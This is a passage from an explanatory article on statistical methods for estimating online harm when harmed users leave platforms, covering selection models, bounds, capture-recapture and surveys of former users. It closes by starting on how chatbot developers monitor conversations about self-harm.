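Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average chance of responding, $S_\pi$ and $S_Y$ are the standard deviations of that chance and of the outcome, and $r_{\pi Y}$ is the correlation between them. For the hypothetical platform, $r_{\pi Y}$ is −1, because abuse alone determines the chance of staying. With $S_\pi = 0.132$, $S_Y = 0.331$ and $\bar{\pi} = 0.85$, the formula again gives −5.1 points.

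The bias tends to be larger when fewer people respond. Bethlehem calculates the largest possible bias for a given response rate. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 volunteers completed, out of 12.8 million adults, the maximum was more than ten times that of a random-sample survey with a 60% response rate. Organised campaigns can also skew volunteer surveys. In 2005 more than 90,000 people voted online for the Dutch book of the year, and 72% chose a new translation of the Bible after Bible societies campaigned for it. Abusers could flood an open survey about harassment just as easily.

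Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact version of the formula. It uses whether each person's answer actually arrived ($R$), rather than their chance of responding:

$$\text{error}=r_{RY}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_Y$$

The three factors in Meng's formula are the correlation between having answered and the answer, a term that depends on the share $f$ of the population that answered, and the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula is plain algebra, so it holds however people came to be in the dataset, as long as their answers are accurate. In the example, the correlation is −0.37, and a survey of all 1,700 stayers is only about as accurate as a random sample of 40 of the original 2,000 users.

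A much smaller correlation can greatly reduce accuracy when $f$ is small. For a large survey before the 2016 American election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate from 2.3 million responses, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people.

Meng's formula can't correct a harm rate by itself, because calculating the correlation it uses requires the true rate, which the survey is meant to estimate.

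### A survey of 250,000 Facebook users a week

COVID-19 vaccination is a rare case in which researchers could check surveys against an independent count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with records of doses given, compiled by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Whom it sampled | Responses per round | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
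|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known phone number or email address | 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A panel recruited by post from a list of home addresses | 1,000 | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its margin of error was still tiny, because the usual calculation covers only random sampling error. The CDC's records also had errors, but the conclusion held when Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of 5% and 10%.

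All three surveys used weights. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. They were also less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. But the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, to mimic the Facebook survey's cruder weights. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the difference between the two surveys therefore came from who took part rather than from the weighting.

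Weighting also increases random error, because counting some people several times makes a result depend on fewer people. The Census survey's weights varied so much that its 75,000 responses had as much random error as roughly 16,000 equally weighted ones. Bradley and colleagues' weighted version of Meng's formula shows that weights help only if they reduce the correlation between answering and the outcome enough to offset the added random error.

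The Facebook survey could not include anyone who had left Facebook, but its error shouldn't be blamed mainly on their absence. Many people had never joined, few of those invited would have replied, and the Census survey had a similar error without sampling from Facebook at all. For harm surveys, this shows that a large sample and sensible weights can still leave an error of 17 points. The size of that error was known only because the CDC had its own count, and no such count exists for online abuse.

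Both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, as their overestimates grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 points by May. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen even if each person's willingness to answer never changed, because the people getting vaccinated changed. The direction of the error can also reverse. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, which examines 34 German surveys, reports that seven of the eight earliest underestimated vaccination, while 24 of all 34 significantly overestimated it. These findings weaken the argument that a biased measure can still reveal a trend.

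### Selection models

Weighting fails when people leave because of the harm itself. In the late 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a method for this situation, which models the outcome and the decision to take part together. For a yes-or-no harm, the two equations are

$$Y=1\ \text{ if }\ X\beta+\varepsilon>0,\qquad R=1\ \text{ if }\ X\gamma+Z\phi+u>0$$

The first equation describes who suffers harm, and the second describes who answers. The terms $\varepsilon$ and $u$ stand for everything the researcher has not measured, and the method estimates the correlation $\rho$ between them. A negative $\rho$ means that, among people with the same measured characteristics, those more likely to suffer harm are less likely to answer. Weighting in effect assumes that $\rho$ is zero.

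The variable $Z$ appears only in the second equation. It must affect whether people answer but be unrelated to whether they were harmed, except through the characteristics in $X$. For example, suppose a platform makes its account-closure page easier to use for 1,000 randomly chosen users and keeps the old page for another 1,000. It then asks both groups about abuse that happened before the change.

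| | Old page | Easier page |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still there | 900 | 850 |
| Victims among those still there | 81 | 56 |

The groups were alike at the start, so the easier page must have let another 50 people leave, 25 of whom were victims. The analyst has learned that half of these leavers had been abused without contacting any of them. (A real platform would need far larger groups, since a difference of 25 victims could partly be chance.)

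The experiment gives no direct information about the 100 people who left even with the old page. The true rate is 13.1% if half of them were victims and 18.1% if all of them were. A selection model fills this gap by assuming a shape for the joint distribution of $\varepsilon$ and $u$, traditionally a bivariate normal (a two-dimensional bell curve). Without a $Z$, the correction would depend entirely on that assumption.

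### How far the HIV corrections can be trusted

The best-known application outside economics is to HIV. National surveys in Africa ask people for a blood sample, and those who know or suspect they are infected may refuse because they fear stigma. As with victims of abuse, the thing researchers are trying to count gives them a reason not to take part.

*Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models* (Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed a 2007 survey in Zambia in which 28% of the 7,146 eligible men had not taken an HIV test. Its two $Z$ variables were which interviewer visited and whether the visit fell on the first day of fieldwork in the area. Some interviewers are more persuasive than others, but they can't affect whether a man is already infected.

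Among the men who took the test, 12% had HIV. Imputation, which fills in missing results using people with similar characteristics, also gave 12%. The selection model gave 21%, which implies that about 44% of the untested men were infected. The estimated correlation was −0.75 for men (confidence interval −0.94 to −0.18) and was not significant for women.

Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models to Adjust Estimates*, obtained almost the same result from the Zambian data, where the correction raised the rate for men from 12.3% to 20.1%. A second version of the method, which models each stage of nonresponse separately, gave 20.0%. The correction was much smaller for men in Zimbabwe, whose rate rose only from 14.8% to 15.1%.

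Data from Lesotho gave Clark and Houle a partial check on the method. The response rate among men there rose from 71% in 2004 to 88% in 2009, but the measured HIV rate stayed at about 19%. This suggests that the men who refused in 2004 had a similar HIV rate to those who took part, which is consistent with the model's tiny correction for that year. However, the true infection rate could have changed in those five years. The two versions of their method also share untestable assumptions, so the agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks.

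Geneletti, Mason and Best (2011), in *Adjusting for selection effects in epidemiologic studies*, point out that the data in the original Zambian study appear to show that refusal depended on infection, but that this finding depends entirely on the choice of $Z$ and the assumed distributions. They argue that any such correction is "essentially a sensitivity analysis" and that researchers should report results under several plausible sets of assumptions instead of one best model.

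Later work supports the criticism. Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, used surveys from seven African countries and tried 19 different shapes for the joint distribution. For Tanzanian men, some shapes gave an HIV rate of about 4–5% and others 6–8%. The other methods disagreed as well:

| Method | HIV rate, Tanzanian men |
|---|---|
| Tested men only | 3.3% |
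| Inverse probability weighting | 3.8% |
| Imputation | 5.4% |
| Best-fitting selection model | 7.9% |

The selection model more than doubled the measured HIV rate, even though 84% of the men had given blood. That estimate is right only if about a third of the men who hadn't given blood had HIV. Palma and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model was wrong. The selection model doesn't always give the highest figure, either. For men in Malawi, it gave 9.2% and imputation gave 16.5%.

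The choice of $Z$ is also open to doubt. If managers send their most persuasive interviewers to difficult areas, and those areas have more HIV, then the interviewer's identity is related to infection after all. Palma and colleagues recommend assigning interviewers at random. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* uses gift vouchers as $Z$ instead, but also notes that the estimates will be wrong if the assumed distribution is wrong.

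Finding a good $Z$ would be harder for online abuse, because most things that keep people on a platform also affect how much abuse they receive. Having many followers, for example, makes an account harder to give up and attracts more strangers. A random change to the account-closure page would avoid this problem, but only the platform could make one. Without a good $Z$, a selection model would produce a precise-looking estimate that depends almost entirely on an assumed curve.

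### Bounds

Analysts can also calculate the range of rates that the data allow, without guessing who left. The rate is 125 in 2,000, or 6.3%, if none of the 300 leavers on the hypothetical platform were victims, and 425 in 2,000, or 21.3%, if all of them were. These limits are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. They require no assumption about why people left, and the true rate of 12.5% lies between them.

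An analyst can narrow the range with modest assumptions. If leavers were harmed at least as often as stayers, the lower end rises to 7.4%. That assumption seems reasonable for severe abuse, but it could be wrong on a platform that casual users are abandoning for a newer rival. Account records can lower the upper end. If nobody had ever messaged, mentioned or replied to 150 of the leavers, and the survey covered only abuse through messages, mentions and replies, then only the other 150 could be victims and the rate could be no higher than 13.8%.

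The distance between the worst-case bounds always equals the share of people whose answers are missing, here 15 percentage points, and a larger sample of stayers can't reduce it. If only 40% of the stayers reply, the answers of 1,320 of the original 2,000 people are missing and the distance grows to 66 points. In the feed-ranking experiment by Stray and colleagues, about 45% of the people who installed the software removed it within a week, so worst-case bounds on any yes-or-no question about everyone who installed it would be at least 45 points apart. Palma and colleagues' bounds for Tanzanian men ran from 2.7% to 20.1%, so they rule out none of the four estimates above.

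For rare harms, even a narrow range can be too imprecise to be useful. In the earlier example where 1% of users suffered a harm and 1.1% of all users left, the bounds are about 0.4% and 1.5%. The upper bound is almost four times the lower, so a regulator couldn't use them to tell whether harm had doubled since the previous year.

Experiments allow a more precise kind of bound, developed by the economist David Lee. Suppose a platform gives 1,000 randomly chosen users a filter that hides abusive messages, and compares them with 1,000 users without it. Six months later, 900 people with the filter remain, and 90 of them (10%) report abuse. Of those without it, 800 remain, and 80 (10%) report abuse. The filter may have helped even though the rates are equal, because it may have kept 100 people who would otherwise have left, and they may have been the ones with the worst experiences.

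Lee's method removes those 100 people from the filter group in the two most extreme ways possible. If the 100 include all 90 people who reported abuse, the reported abuse rate among the remaining 800 is 0%. If they include none of them, the rate is 90 in 800, or 11.3%. Among people who would have stayed with or without the filter, the filter's effect on this rate is therefore between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 1.3. Because this range includes both a reduction and an increase, the data no longer suggest that the filter failed, though they don't establish that it worked.

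Lee's method requires random assignment and a filter that never makes anyone leave who would otherwise have stayed. If a filter kept 50 abused people on the platform but annoyed 50 others into leaving, the filtered and unfiltered groups would end up the same size, and the method would wrongly find nothing to correct. The bounds are close together when few people leave, as in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, the Indian feed experiment, which used the method successfully on a platform's own data about toxic posts. But Lee bounds describe only people who would have stayed with or without the filter, so they exclude anyone whom abuse would have driven out regardless.

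### How different would the leavers have to be?

Bounds cover every possibility, even the absurd one that all 300 leavers were victims. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers work out how unusual the leavers would have to be to overturn a particular conclusion, then judge whether that is plausible.

Suppose the platform in the example cites its measured rate of 7.4% to claim that fewer than 10% of its users suffer abuse. The true rate reaches 10% if 200 of the original 2,000 users were victims, which means 75 of the 300 people who left. The claim is therefore wrong if more than a quarter of the people who left were victims, about 3.4 times the rate among those who stayed. By the odds rule, it is wrong if relative retention is below 0.71.

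The evidence from earlier sections gives some idea of what values are realistic. Dividing the measured odds by each value of relative retention gives a corrected rate:

| Relative retention | Where the value comes from | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Harassed German girls, if only they left | 7.7% |
| 0.77 | Severely harassed Americans who had quit a service | 9.3% |
| 0.56 | Wikipedia newcomers after a toxic comment | 12.4% |

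The announcement's claim holds up under the first two corrections but not the third. It would be doubtful for a platform full of newcomers, though believable for one with long-standing users. None of these values comes from the platform in question, so the corrections test the claim but don't estimate the true rate. They are still far more informative than reporting 7.4% with a small margin of error.

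Claims about trends need a separate calculation. If a measured rate falls from 10% to 8%, the odds fall by 22%. A drop in relative retention from 0.90 to 0.70 would produce the same fall with no change in actual harm, but a constant relative retention, however low, could not. To make its trend credible, a company should therefore show that harmed users are not leaving faster than before, compared with everyone else. It could use its own records, for instance to track how many people who report abuse are still on the platform six months later. This would miss victims who never report, who may leave at a different rate.

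Geneletti and colleagues recommend using outside evidence in the same way in selection models, to set a plausible starting range for the unknown correlation. For the Zambian survey, they suggest data from neighbouring Malawi on how often people with HIV refuse a test. The equivalent for online abuse would be a study that followed victims after they left a platform. One good study could narrow the plausible range for many platforms.

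| Method | What it assumes | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by sex, age and so on | Within each group, leavers resemble stayers | Harm itself makes people leave |
| Inverse probability weighting | Records capture why harmed people leave, and everyone had some chance of staying | Unrecorded or misrecorded abuse; a kind of victim who always leaves |
| Selection model | Something affects staying but not harm, and the unmeasured factors follow a known distribution | No such variable, or the wrong distribution |
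| Worst-case bounds | Stayers answer accurately, and the number missing is known | Many people missing, which makes the range too wide to use |
| Lee bounds | Random assignment, and a treatment that affects leaving in one direction only | A treatment that keeps some people and drives others away |
| Sensitivity analysis | A defensible range for how leavers differ | No evidence on leavers from which to choose the range |

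## How can people who have left be reached?

All statistical corrections for departures are made without knowing how many of the people who left had been harmed. The most direct way to find out is to ask some of them.

### Interviewing a random sample of leavers

On the hypothetical platform of 2,000 people, 300 users left, and 125 of them were victims. Suppose the platform picks 60 of the 300 at random, and interviewers reach all 60 and find 25 victims. That is 41.7% of the sample, which gives an estimate of 125 victims among the 300 who left. Adding the 125 victims who stayed gives 250 in 2,000, or 12.5%, which is the true rate.

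$$\hat{p}=\frac{\text{harmed stayers}+\text{leavers}\times\dfrac{\text{harmed leavers interviewed}}{\text{leavers interviewed}}}{\text{everyone at the start}}$$

Another random draw might have contained 21 victims or 29, which would move the estimate by one percentage point. The 95% margin of error is about two points either way. Without the interviews, the worst-case bounds ran from 6.3% to 21.3%, so 60 interviews narrowed a 15-point range to about four points. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, proposed this approach in 1946 for people who did not return postal questionnaires.

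Choosing former users at random matters more than interviewing many of them. If the platform instead invited all former users to come forward, and 75 of the 100 who replied were victims, the same formula would give 17.5%.

Victims may also refuse interviews more often than other leavers. Suppose that 10 of the 25 victims in the sample and 28 of the 35 others agree to talk. Victims then make up 26% of the interviews and the estimate is 10.2%, which still removes more than half of the error from surveying stayers alone. Here, adding the interviews would make the estimate worse only if other leavers were more than nine times as likely as victims to agree.

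Researchers also know how many people refused. If all 22 refusers were victims, the rate would be 14.3%, and if none were, it would be 8.8%. These bounds don't account for sampling error, but they are much tighter than before.

Finding people is the harder problem. Someone who stopped logging in still has an account with an email address attached, but someone who deleted the account may have asked the company to erase everything. A platform that can reach only lapsed users will miss the people who left most decisively. Outside researchers usually have no list of former users.

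### Surveying the whole population

A survey that samples from the general population doesn't need such a list. In *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions*, Enock, Johansson and colleagues (2023) asked 4,012 adults in Great Britain about content on social media that they considered harmful. They found that 66% had seen such content and 29% had received some aimed at them. Respondents did not have to be current users, but the question had no time limit. Someone who received abuse in 2015 would still answer yes in any later survey, so this kind of figure is little help in judging whether last year was safer than the year before.

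Questions about a short period have the opposite problem. The Neely Social Media Index, a University of Southern California survey, asks American adults whether anything on the services they use has affected them negatively in the past 28 days. According to *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, the share who said yes fell from one in three in spring 2023 to 26.75% a year later. People who quit a platform more than 28 days ago are still in the survey, but they can't report bad experiences there. The national figure can fall because platforms improved or because people left them.

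The evidence in the post best supports a decline in bad experiences on some platforms rather than all. Rates fell by 37% on Nextdoor, 36% on Reddit, 34% on TikTok and 21% on Facebook, while Instagram, LinkedIn and Discord had small increases that could be due to chance. The post also considers whether respondents had learned that answering yes leads to more questions. It does not consider departures as an explanation, although each platform's rate covers only the people using it at the time.

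Departures probably don't explain much of these declines. People who reported a bad experience in one round of the survey were more likely to report one in another, with a correlation of about 0.35. If average risk stayed the same, people without a bad experience in one round would have a risk about 35% below average in the next. So even if everyone with a bad experience had quit and everyone else had stayed, the rate would have fallen by only about 35%, which is less than it fell for Nextdoor and Reddit. This calculation is rough, because the correlation covers all services together and departures over several rounds could add up. But nowhere near all unhappy users left, and Reddit was growing.

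Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, which follows the index to January 2025, reports that X had lost more than a quarter of its monthly American adult users since March 2023. The remaining users had bad experiences at about the same rate as before, which was among the highest of any service. If a quarter of users leave and the rate among the rest holds steady, the share of all adults with bad experiences on X falls by a quarter, even though X is no safer.

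A flat rate among the remaining users could mean that happy and unhappy users left equally often, or that unhappy users left faster while X got worse for everyone else. The index could distinguish between these explanations because it surveys the same adults repeatedly. Researchers would take the respondents who used X in spring 2023 and compare the share who had quit by 2025 among those who had reported a bad experience and those who hadn't. Motyl does not make this comparison, but mentions several academic projects that will analyse how individual answers change.

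Other surveys include former users but don't ask them about their experience. In early 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,123 American adults, but asked only the 1,297 who currently used X about their experience there. Of those, 37% called it mostly positive and 23% mostly negative. These figures leave out people who had left X because their experience was mostly negative, though the sample probably included some.

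There would have been enough recent leavers to change the results. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 21% of adults used X. If a quarter of users had recently left by then, about 7% of adults were recent leavers, or roughly 350 people in a sample of 5,000. If 70% of them had had a mostly negative experience, the rate for current and recent users together would be about 35% instead of 23%. The 70% is a guess, but one extra question could have measured it.

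The newest survey of American teenagers can capture some harm to those who have left a platform. *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a national sample of 482 people aged 13 to 17 between February and December 2025. It asked about their experiences over the past four weeks online, offline and on each of 20 platforms. Across all these settings, 29.6% of the teenagers had experienced harassment directly. A girl who left Instagram because her classmates harassed her would still be counted if they kept harassing her at school or on Snapchat.

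However, the figures for individual platforms again cover only users. Of TikTok users, 42.8% blamed it for disrupted sleep, while 11.3% of people who sent text messages blamed texting. A boy who deleted TikTok in January because he could not sleep would not be among those users in March. The sample of 482 respondents also contains few people who have recently left any one platform.

A survey's definition of harm also matters. The British government commissioned Revealing Reality's *Online Harms Feasibility Study* (2021) to find out whether four kinds of harm, including cyberbullying and online abuse, could be measured. Its researchers interviewed 24 experts and reviewed existing measures. They distinguished hazards, such as an abusive message, from the harm a hazard does to a particular person, and their examples of harm included retreating from social life and deleting social media. If a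 survey counts leaving because of abuse as a harm, its measure of harm rises when abuse drives people away, whereas most existing measures fall when people leave. Some people are happier after quitting, so the survey would have to ask whether they wanted to leave.

The study concluded that existing sources could not reliably track online harm over time, mostly because nobody had designed them to. A better population survey would ask which services people had used at any point in the past year, what happened on each, and whether and why they had stopped. Respondents would misremember some dates, but that error is likely to be smaller than the error from leaving out people who have left, at least for severe abuse, which people don't easily forget.

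### Following the same people wherever they go

Researchers can rely less on people's memories if they choose a group, called a cohort, before the harm happens and keep in touch with it over time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a simple cohort when it compared abuse of the same 100 members of Congress, but the comparison depended on politicians being unable to leave Facebook. To study ordinary users, researchers have to keep following people after they leave the platform.

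Suppose university researchers recruit all 2,000 users of the hypothetical platform at the start and record their phone numbers. Six months later they call everyone, including the 300 who left. People who want nothing more to do with the platform may still take a call from a university. If 80% of victims and 90% of the others answer, the researchers find 200 victims among 1,775 people, or 11.3%. This still misses some victims, but it is much closer to the true rate of 12.5% than the 7.4% from surveying only the people who stayed.

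A cohort also records the order of events. If someone reports abuse in March and has quit by June, the abuse came first. A single survey, by contrast, relies on her account of why she left. In the next call, researchers can find out whether leaving ended the abuse or it followed her to another service.

The main weaknesses of a cohort are that it goes out of date and may be too small. It excludes anyone who joins the platform after recruitment, and on Wikipedia newcomers were the most likely to leave after a toxic comment, so researchers would have to start new cohorts regularly. If a harm affects 1% of users a year, a cohort of 2,000 will contain only about 20 victims, too few to learn much about who leaves.

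Surveying the same people repeatedly can also change their answers, because they may learn that saying yes leads to more questions. A 2024 post on the Neely index argues that respondents were highly unlikely to be saying no for this reason, partly because the same people kept reporting bad experiences. That is weak evidence, because people could report fewer experiences each time and still rank the same relative to one another. Better evidence is that the decline in reports happened mainly on a couple of platforms that had changed how they handled moderation and politics. Adding new respondents in each round would give a direct check, because they would not yet have learned to avoid the follow-up questions.

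### Reaching people through the people they know

Surveys rarely reach people with uncommon experiences, and those who have withdrawn from public life are unlikely to answer one. Researchers who study HIV, drug use and human trafficking have the same difficulty, and have developed methods that reach people through their social contacts.

In the network scale-up method, researchers ask a random sample of the public about their acquaintances. If 2,000 adults know 300 people each, they have 600,000 acquaintances between them. Suppose they report that 1,200 of those people closed an account in the past year because of abuse. That is 0.2%, so in a country with 50 million adults the estimate would be 100,000:

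$$\hat{N}=\frac{\text{affected people whom respondents know}}{\text{all the people whom respondents know}}\times\text{population}$$

Researchers can ask survey respondents how many victims they know, then scale up the answers using an estimate of how many people each respondent knows. To make that estimate, they can ask how many Michaels the respondent knows and compare the answer with the number of Michaels in the country. Victims don't have to respond themselves, so the method can include people who went offline entirely. But it counts only what acquaintances have heard about. If only a quarter of the people who know each victim know why she left Instagram, the estimate will be a quarter of the true number. The method is therefore better suited to visible departures than to sexual deepfakes, which many victims tell nobody about.

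In respondent-driven sampling, researchers interview a few victims, who each invite others, who invite others in turn. People with many contacts are more likely to be invited, so researchers give their answers less weight. This method refines the snowball sampling that Posetti and colleagues used to reach women in public life.

The method can show what share of a group left a platform or went to the police, but not how large the group is. It also works only if members know one another. Women journalists often do, but women whose photographs were altered by the same man may not. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity* (2017) combines this kind of recruitment with the overlap method described next. It also uses hashing, which turns identifying details into codes so that researchers can tell when the same person appears twice without keeping a name.

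### Estimating from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture comes from counting fish. A biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later sees how many of a second catch have marks. With people, two organisations' lists take the place of the two catches. If a helpline has 200 cases, the police have 150 and 60 are on both lists, then the helpline's list contains 40% of the police's cases. If it also contains 40% of all cases, the total is 200 divided by 0.4, or 500. As Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, write it, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the lists and $m$ for the overlap,

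$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{200\times150}{60}=500$$

The two lists contain 290 different people, so an estimated 210 are on neither. The estimate works if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so comparing the two can't show how many harmed people never made the news. Suppose 1,000 people suffer some harm and only 500 of their stories reach the press. If the databases pick up 200 and 150 of these stories independently and share 60, the capture-recapture formula gives 200 × 150 / 60 = 500, which is the number of stories in the news. The estimate misses the other 500 people because they had no chance of being on either list.

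In practice the estimate would probably be even lower, because both databases are more likely to include a story that hundreds of outlets covered than one that appeared in a single local paper. If this raised the overlap from 60 to 100 cases, the estimate would drop to 300, even though each database held as many cases as before.

Binette and Steorts prove a general version of this. If some people are more likely than others to appear on lists, and this affects two lists equally, a two-list estimate tends to be too low. In one of their examples, people have, on average, a one in nine chance of being on each list, but the chances vary a great deal. Together, the lists contain about 20% of the population, and the formula estimates only five ninths of the true total. With three or more lists, the estimate can be too high or too low.

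Lists can also depend on each other directly. If the police refer every victim to the helpline, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, while a helpline that advises callers to avoid the police has the opposite effect. Spelling mistakes and false names hide matches, which raises the estimate. If 10 of the 60 matches went unnoticed, the estimate would rise from 500 to 600.

### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

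The best-known recent argument about the method concerns modern slavery, which covers forced labour, forced marriage and human trafficking. In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman estimated for the British government that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The estimate was part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman used six lists, from councils, charities, police forces, other government bodies, the public and the National Crime Agency. The lists contained 2,744 people, about 91% of whom were on only one.

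With several lists, analysts can allow for links between pairs, for example if police forces and charities often meet the same victims. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected that the original analysis used the data to decide which links to include, then calculated its margin of error as if those links had been known in advance. When they included every pairwise link, the estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to roughly 6,000 to 21,000. In their simulations, an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time could do so as little as 39% of the time.

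Their other objection concerns links among three lists. Suppose that being known to the police triples the odds of being known to a charity. The original model assumes that this tripling is the same among people the council knows about and people it doesn't. Nobody can check that for people on no list, who are the people the method is meant to count. *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. *Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) pointed to a model with two three-way links that fitted the data about as well and estimated half as many victims.

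Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, also tested the estimate with another established approach, which gave about 23,000. Leaving out the list of cases reported by the public, which often lacked the detail needed for matching, reduced the result to about 11,400. This fits the idea that missed matches push estimates up.

| Analysis of the 2013 data | Estimate | 95% interval |
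|---|---|---|
| Original method, five lists | 11,300 | 9,900–13,100 |
| All pairwise links (Whitehead and colleagues) | 11,200 | 6,200–20,800 |
| Two three-way links (Whitehead and colleagues) | 5,600 | 4,400–7,500 |
| Graphical models (Silverman) | 23,000 | 10,400–33,300 |
| Graphical models without the public's reports (Silverman) | 11,400 | 9,500–13,500 |

Estimates from Dutch data were even less stable. Silverman found that merging the two smallest of six lists raised the estimate for 2010 to 2015 from about 60,000 victims to 146,000, although the people on the lists were the same.

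Binette and Steorts tested the methods on groups whose size was already known. For instance, 94 people were on the British councils' list and 40 of them were also on at least one other list, so each method had to estimate the 94 from the 40. Across 11 such tests, the best method's intervals contained the right answer 90% of the time, and its estimates were somewhat too low on average. The results are encouraging, but the test is easier than the real problem, as Binette and Steorts point out, because everybody in it had come into contact with at least one organisation.

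Officials have disagreed as well. In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method, citing changes in the data and problems with the model. The same month, in ONS's *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020), Silverman called his work "always tentative" and said the figure was probably conservative. But the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review by researchers at the University of Nottingham, recommends the method as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the overall total. The review lists five other estimates for Britain, from 8,300 to 136,000, which differ in their definitions as well as their methods.

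For online abuse, the safest use of capture-recapture is to estimate a lower bound on the number of victims, using lists from organisations that meet victims in different ways. Publishing the results of several reasonable models side by side would help, because a single figure with a narrow interval would give false confidence.

### Helplines, police and other records

Helplines and police forces can hear from people who have left a platform, because calling them doesn't require an account. But they count only people who sought help, and their coverage varies. Revealing Reality cites police figures of 1,605 online hate crimes in England and Wales in 2017/18, about 2% of all hate crimes, but only 30 of 44 forces had supplied data. Anonymous helplines may also count the same caller several times.

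These records become much more useful alongside a random survey of the population. Suppose a helpline recorded 300 different victims of sexual deepfakes in a year, and a survey finds 50 victims, five of whom say they called it. If a tenth of all victims called, there were about 3,000 victims. This is capture-recapture with the survey as the second list. Because the survey is random, the two lists are independent, which can't be assumed of two organisations' files. Victims still have to be willing to answer the survey, and with only five callers the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1,400 to 9,000.

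Organisations sometimes keep records of people who refuse their help. According to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's review, British councils have been compiling lists of potential slavery victims who chose not to enter the official support system. The review recommends adding these lists to future estimates. The people on them are probably on no other list. For online abuse, a charity might have a similar record of people who asked for advice but declined to report the abuse to the platform or the police.

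The way organisations store records can destroy information researchers need. The British government now merges several referrals of the same person into one record, which removes the evidence that more than one organisation found them. The review recommends keeping the source of each referral, because researchers need the overlap between sources to estimate how many people no organisation found.

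### The burden on victims

A woman who closed her account to escape a stalker may not want an email asking about it. The message could frighten her, or someone she lives with could read it. If it comes from the platform that failed to help her, she may reasonably ignore it.

As a precaution, researchers can send a neutral invitation, for example to a study of how people use online services. They then explain the subject and ask for consent before asking any questions about abuse. A neutral invitation also avoids the uneven response rates that mentioning harassment can cause.

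Random subsampling keeps the burden on leavers small. In the example, researchers contact only 60 of the 300 leavers, which gives interviewers more time for each. Members of a cohort can also say at the start whether and how researchers may contact them later. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, but researchers at least know how many refused.

The Nottingham review recommends involving survivors in designing a survey. They can advise on how to approach people, help train interviewers and prepare a plan for when someone becomes distressed. Words such as "threaten", "force" and "coerce" need particular care. For a study of trafficking among migrants in the United States, researchers met repeatedly with a community advisory board to revise individual words and their Spanish translations.

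Letting people skip questions also protects them, but researchers then have to decide how to handle incomplete answers. Posetti and colleagues excluded anyone who had skipped a key question, which removed nearly half of their valid responses. They could have kept those people and reported a range to account for the missing answers, which would have let victims skip questions without being dropped from the count.

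Methods that use existing records don't require interviewing victims, but matching people across lists requires names or other identifying details, which victims may have given in confidence. Silverman describes a common solution, in which one trusted person matches the records and gives the statistician only the totals. For a study in New Orleans, even the names of the organisations were too sensitive to share, so Silverman worked from a table in which the lists were labelled A to H. Without this protection, some of those organisations could not have taken part.

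## How should deployed AI systems be monitored when harmed people leave?

Outside researchers have to find people who have left a platform, but a chatbot company logs their conversations before they leave. If a man deletes ChatGPT after a cruel reply, OpenAI still has the transcript until it erases its copy. Whether his case affects any published figure depends on what the company searches for in its logs and whom it counts.

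### What developers watch after release

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm in late 2025. A classifier, in this case a small AI model, scans conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to a helpline. Users can also rate replies with a thumbs up or down, or share a whole conversation through a Feedback button. Anthropic tests newer models by having them continue some of these shared conversations, which an older model may have handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. The test is useful, but people who left and never came back are unlikely to have shared their conversations first.

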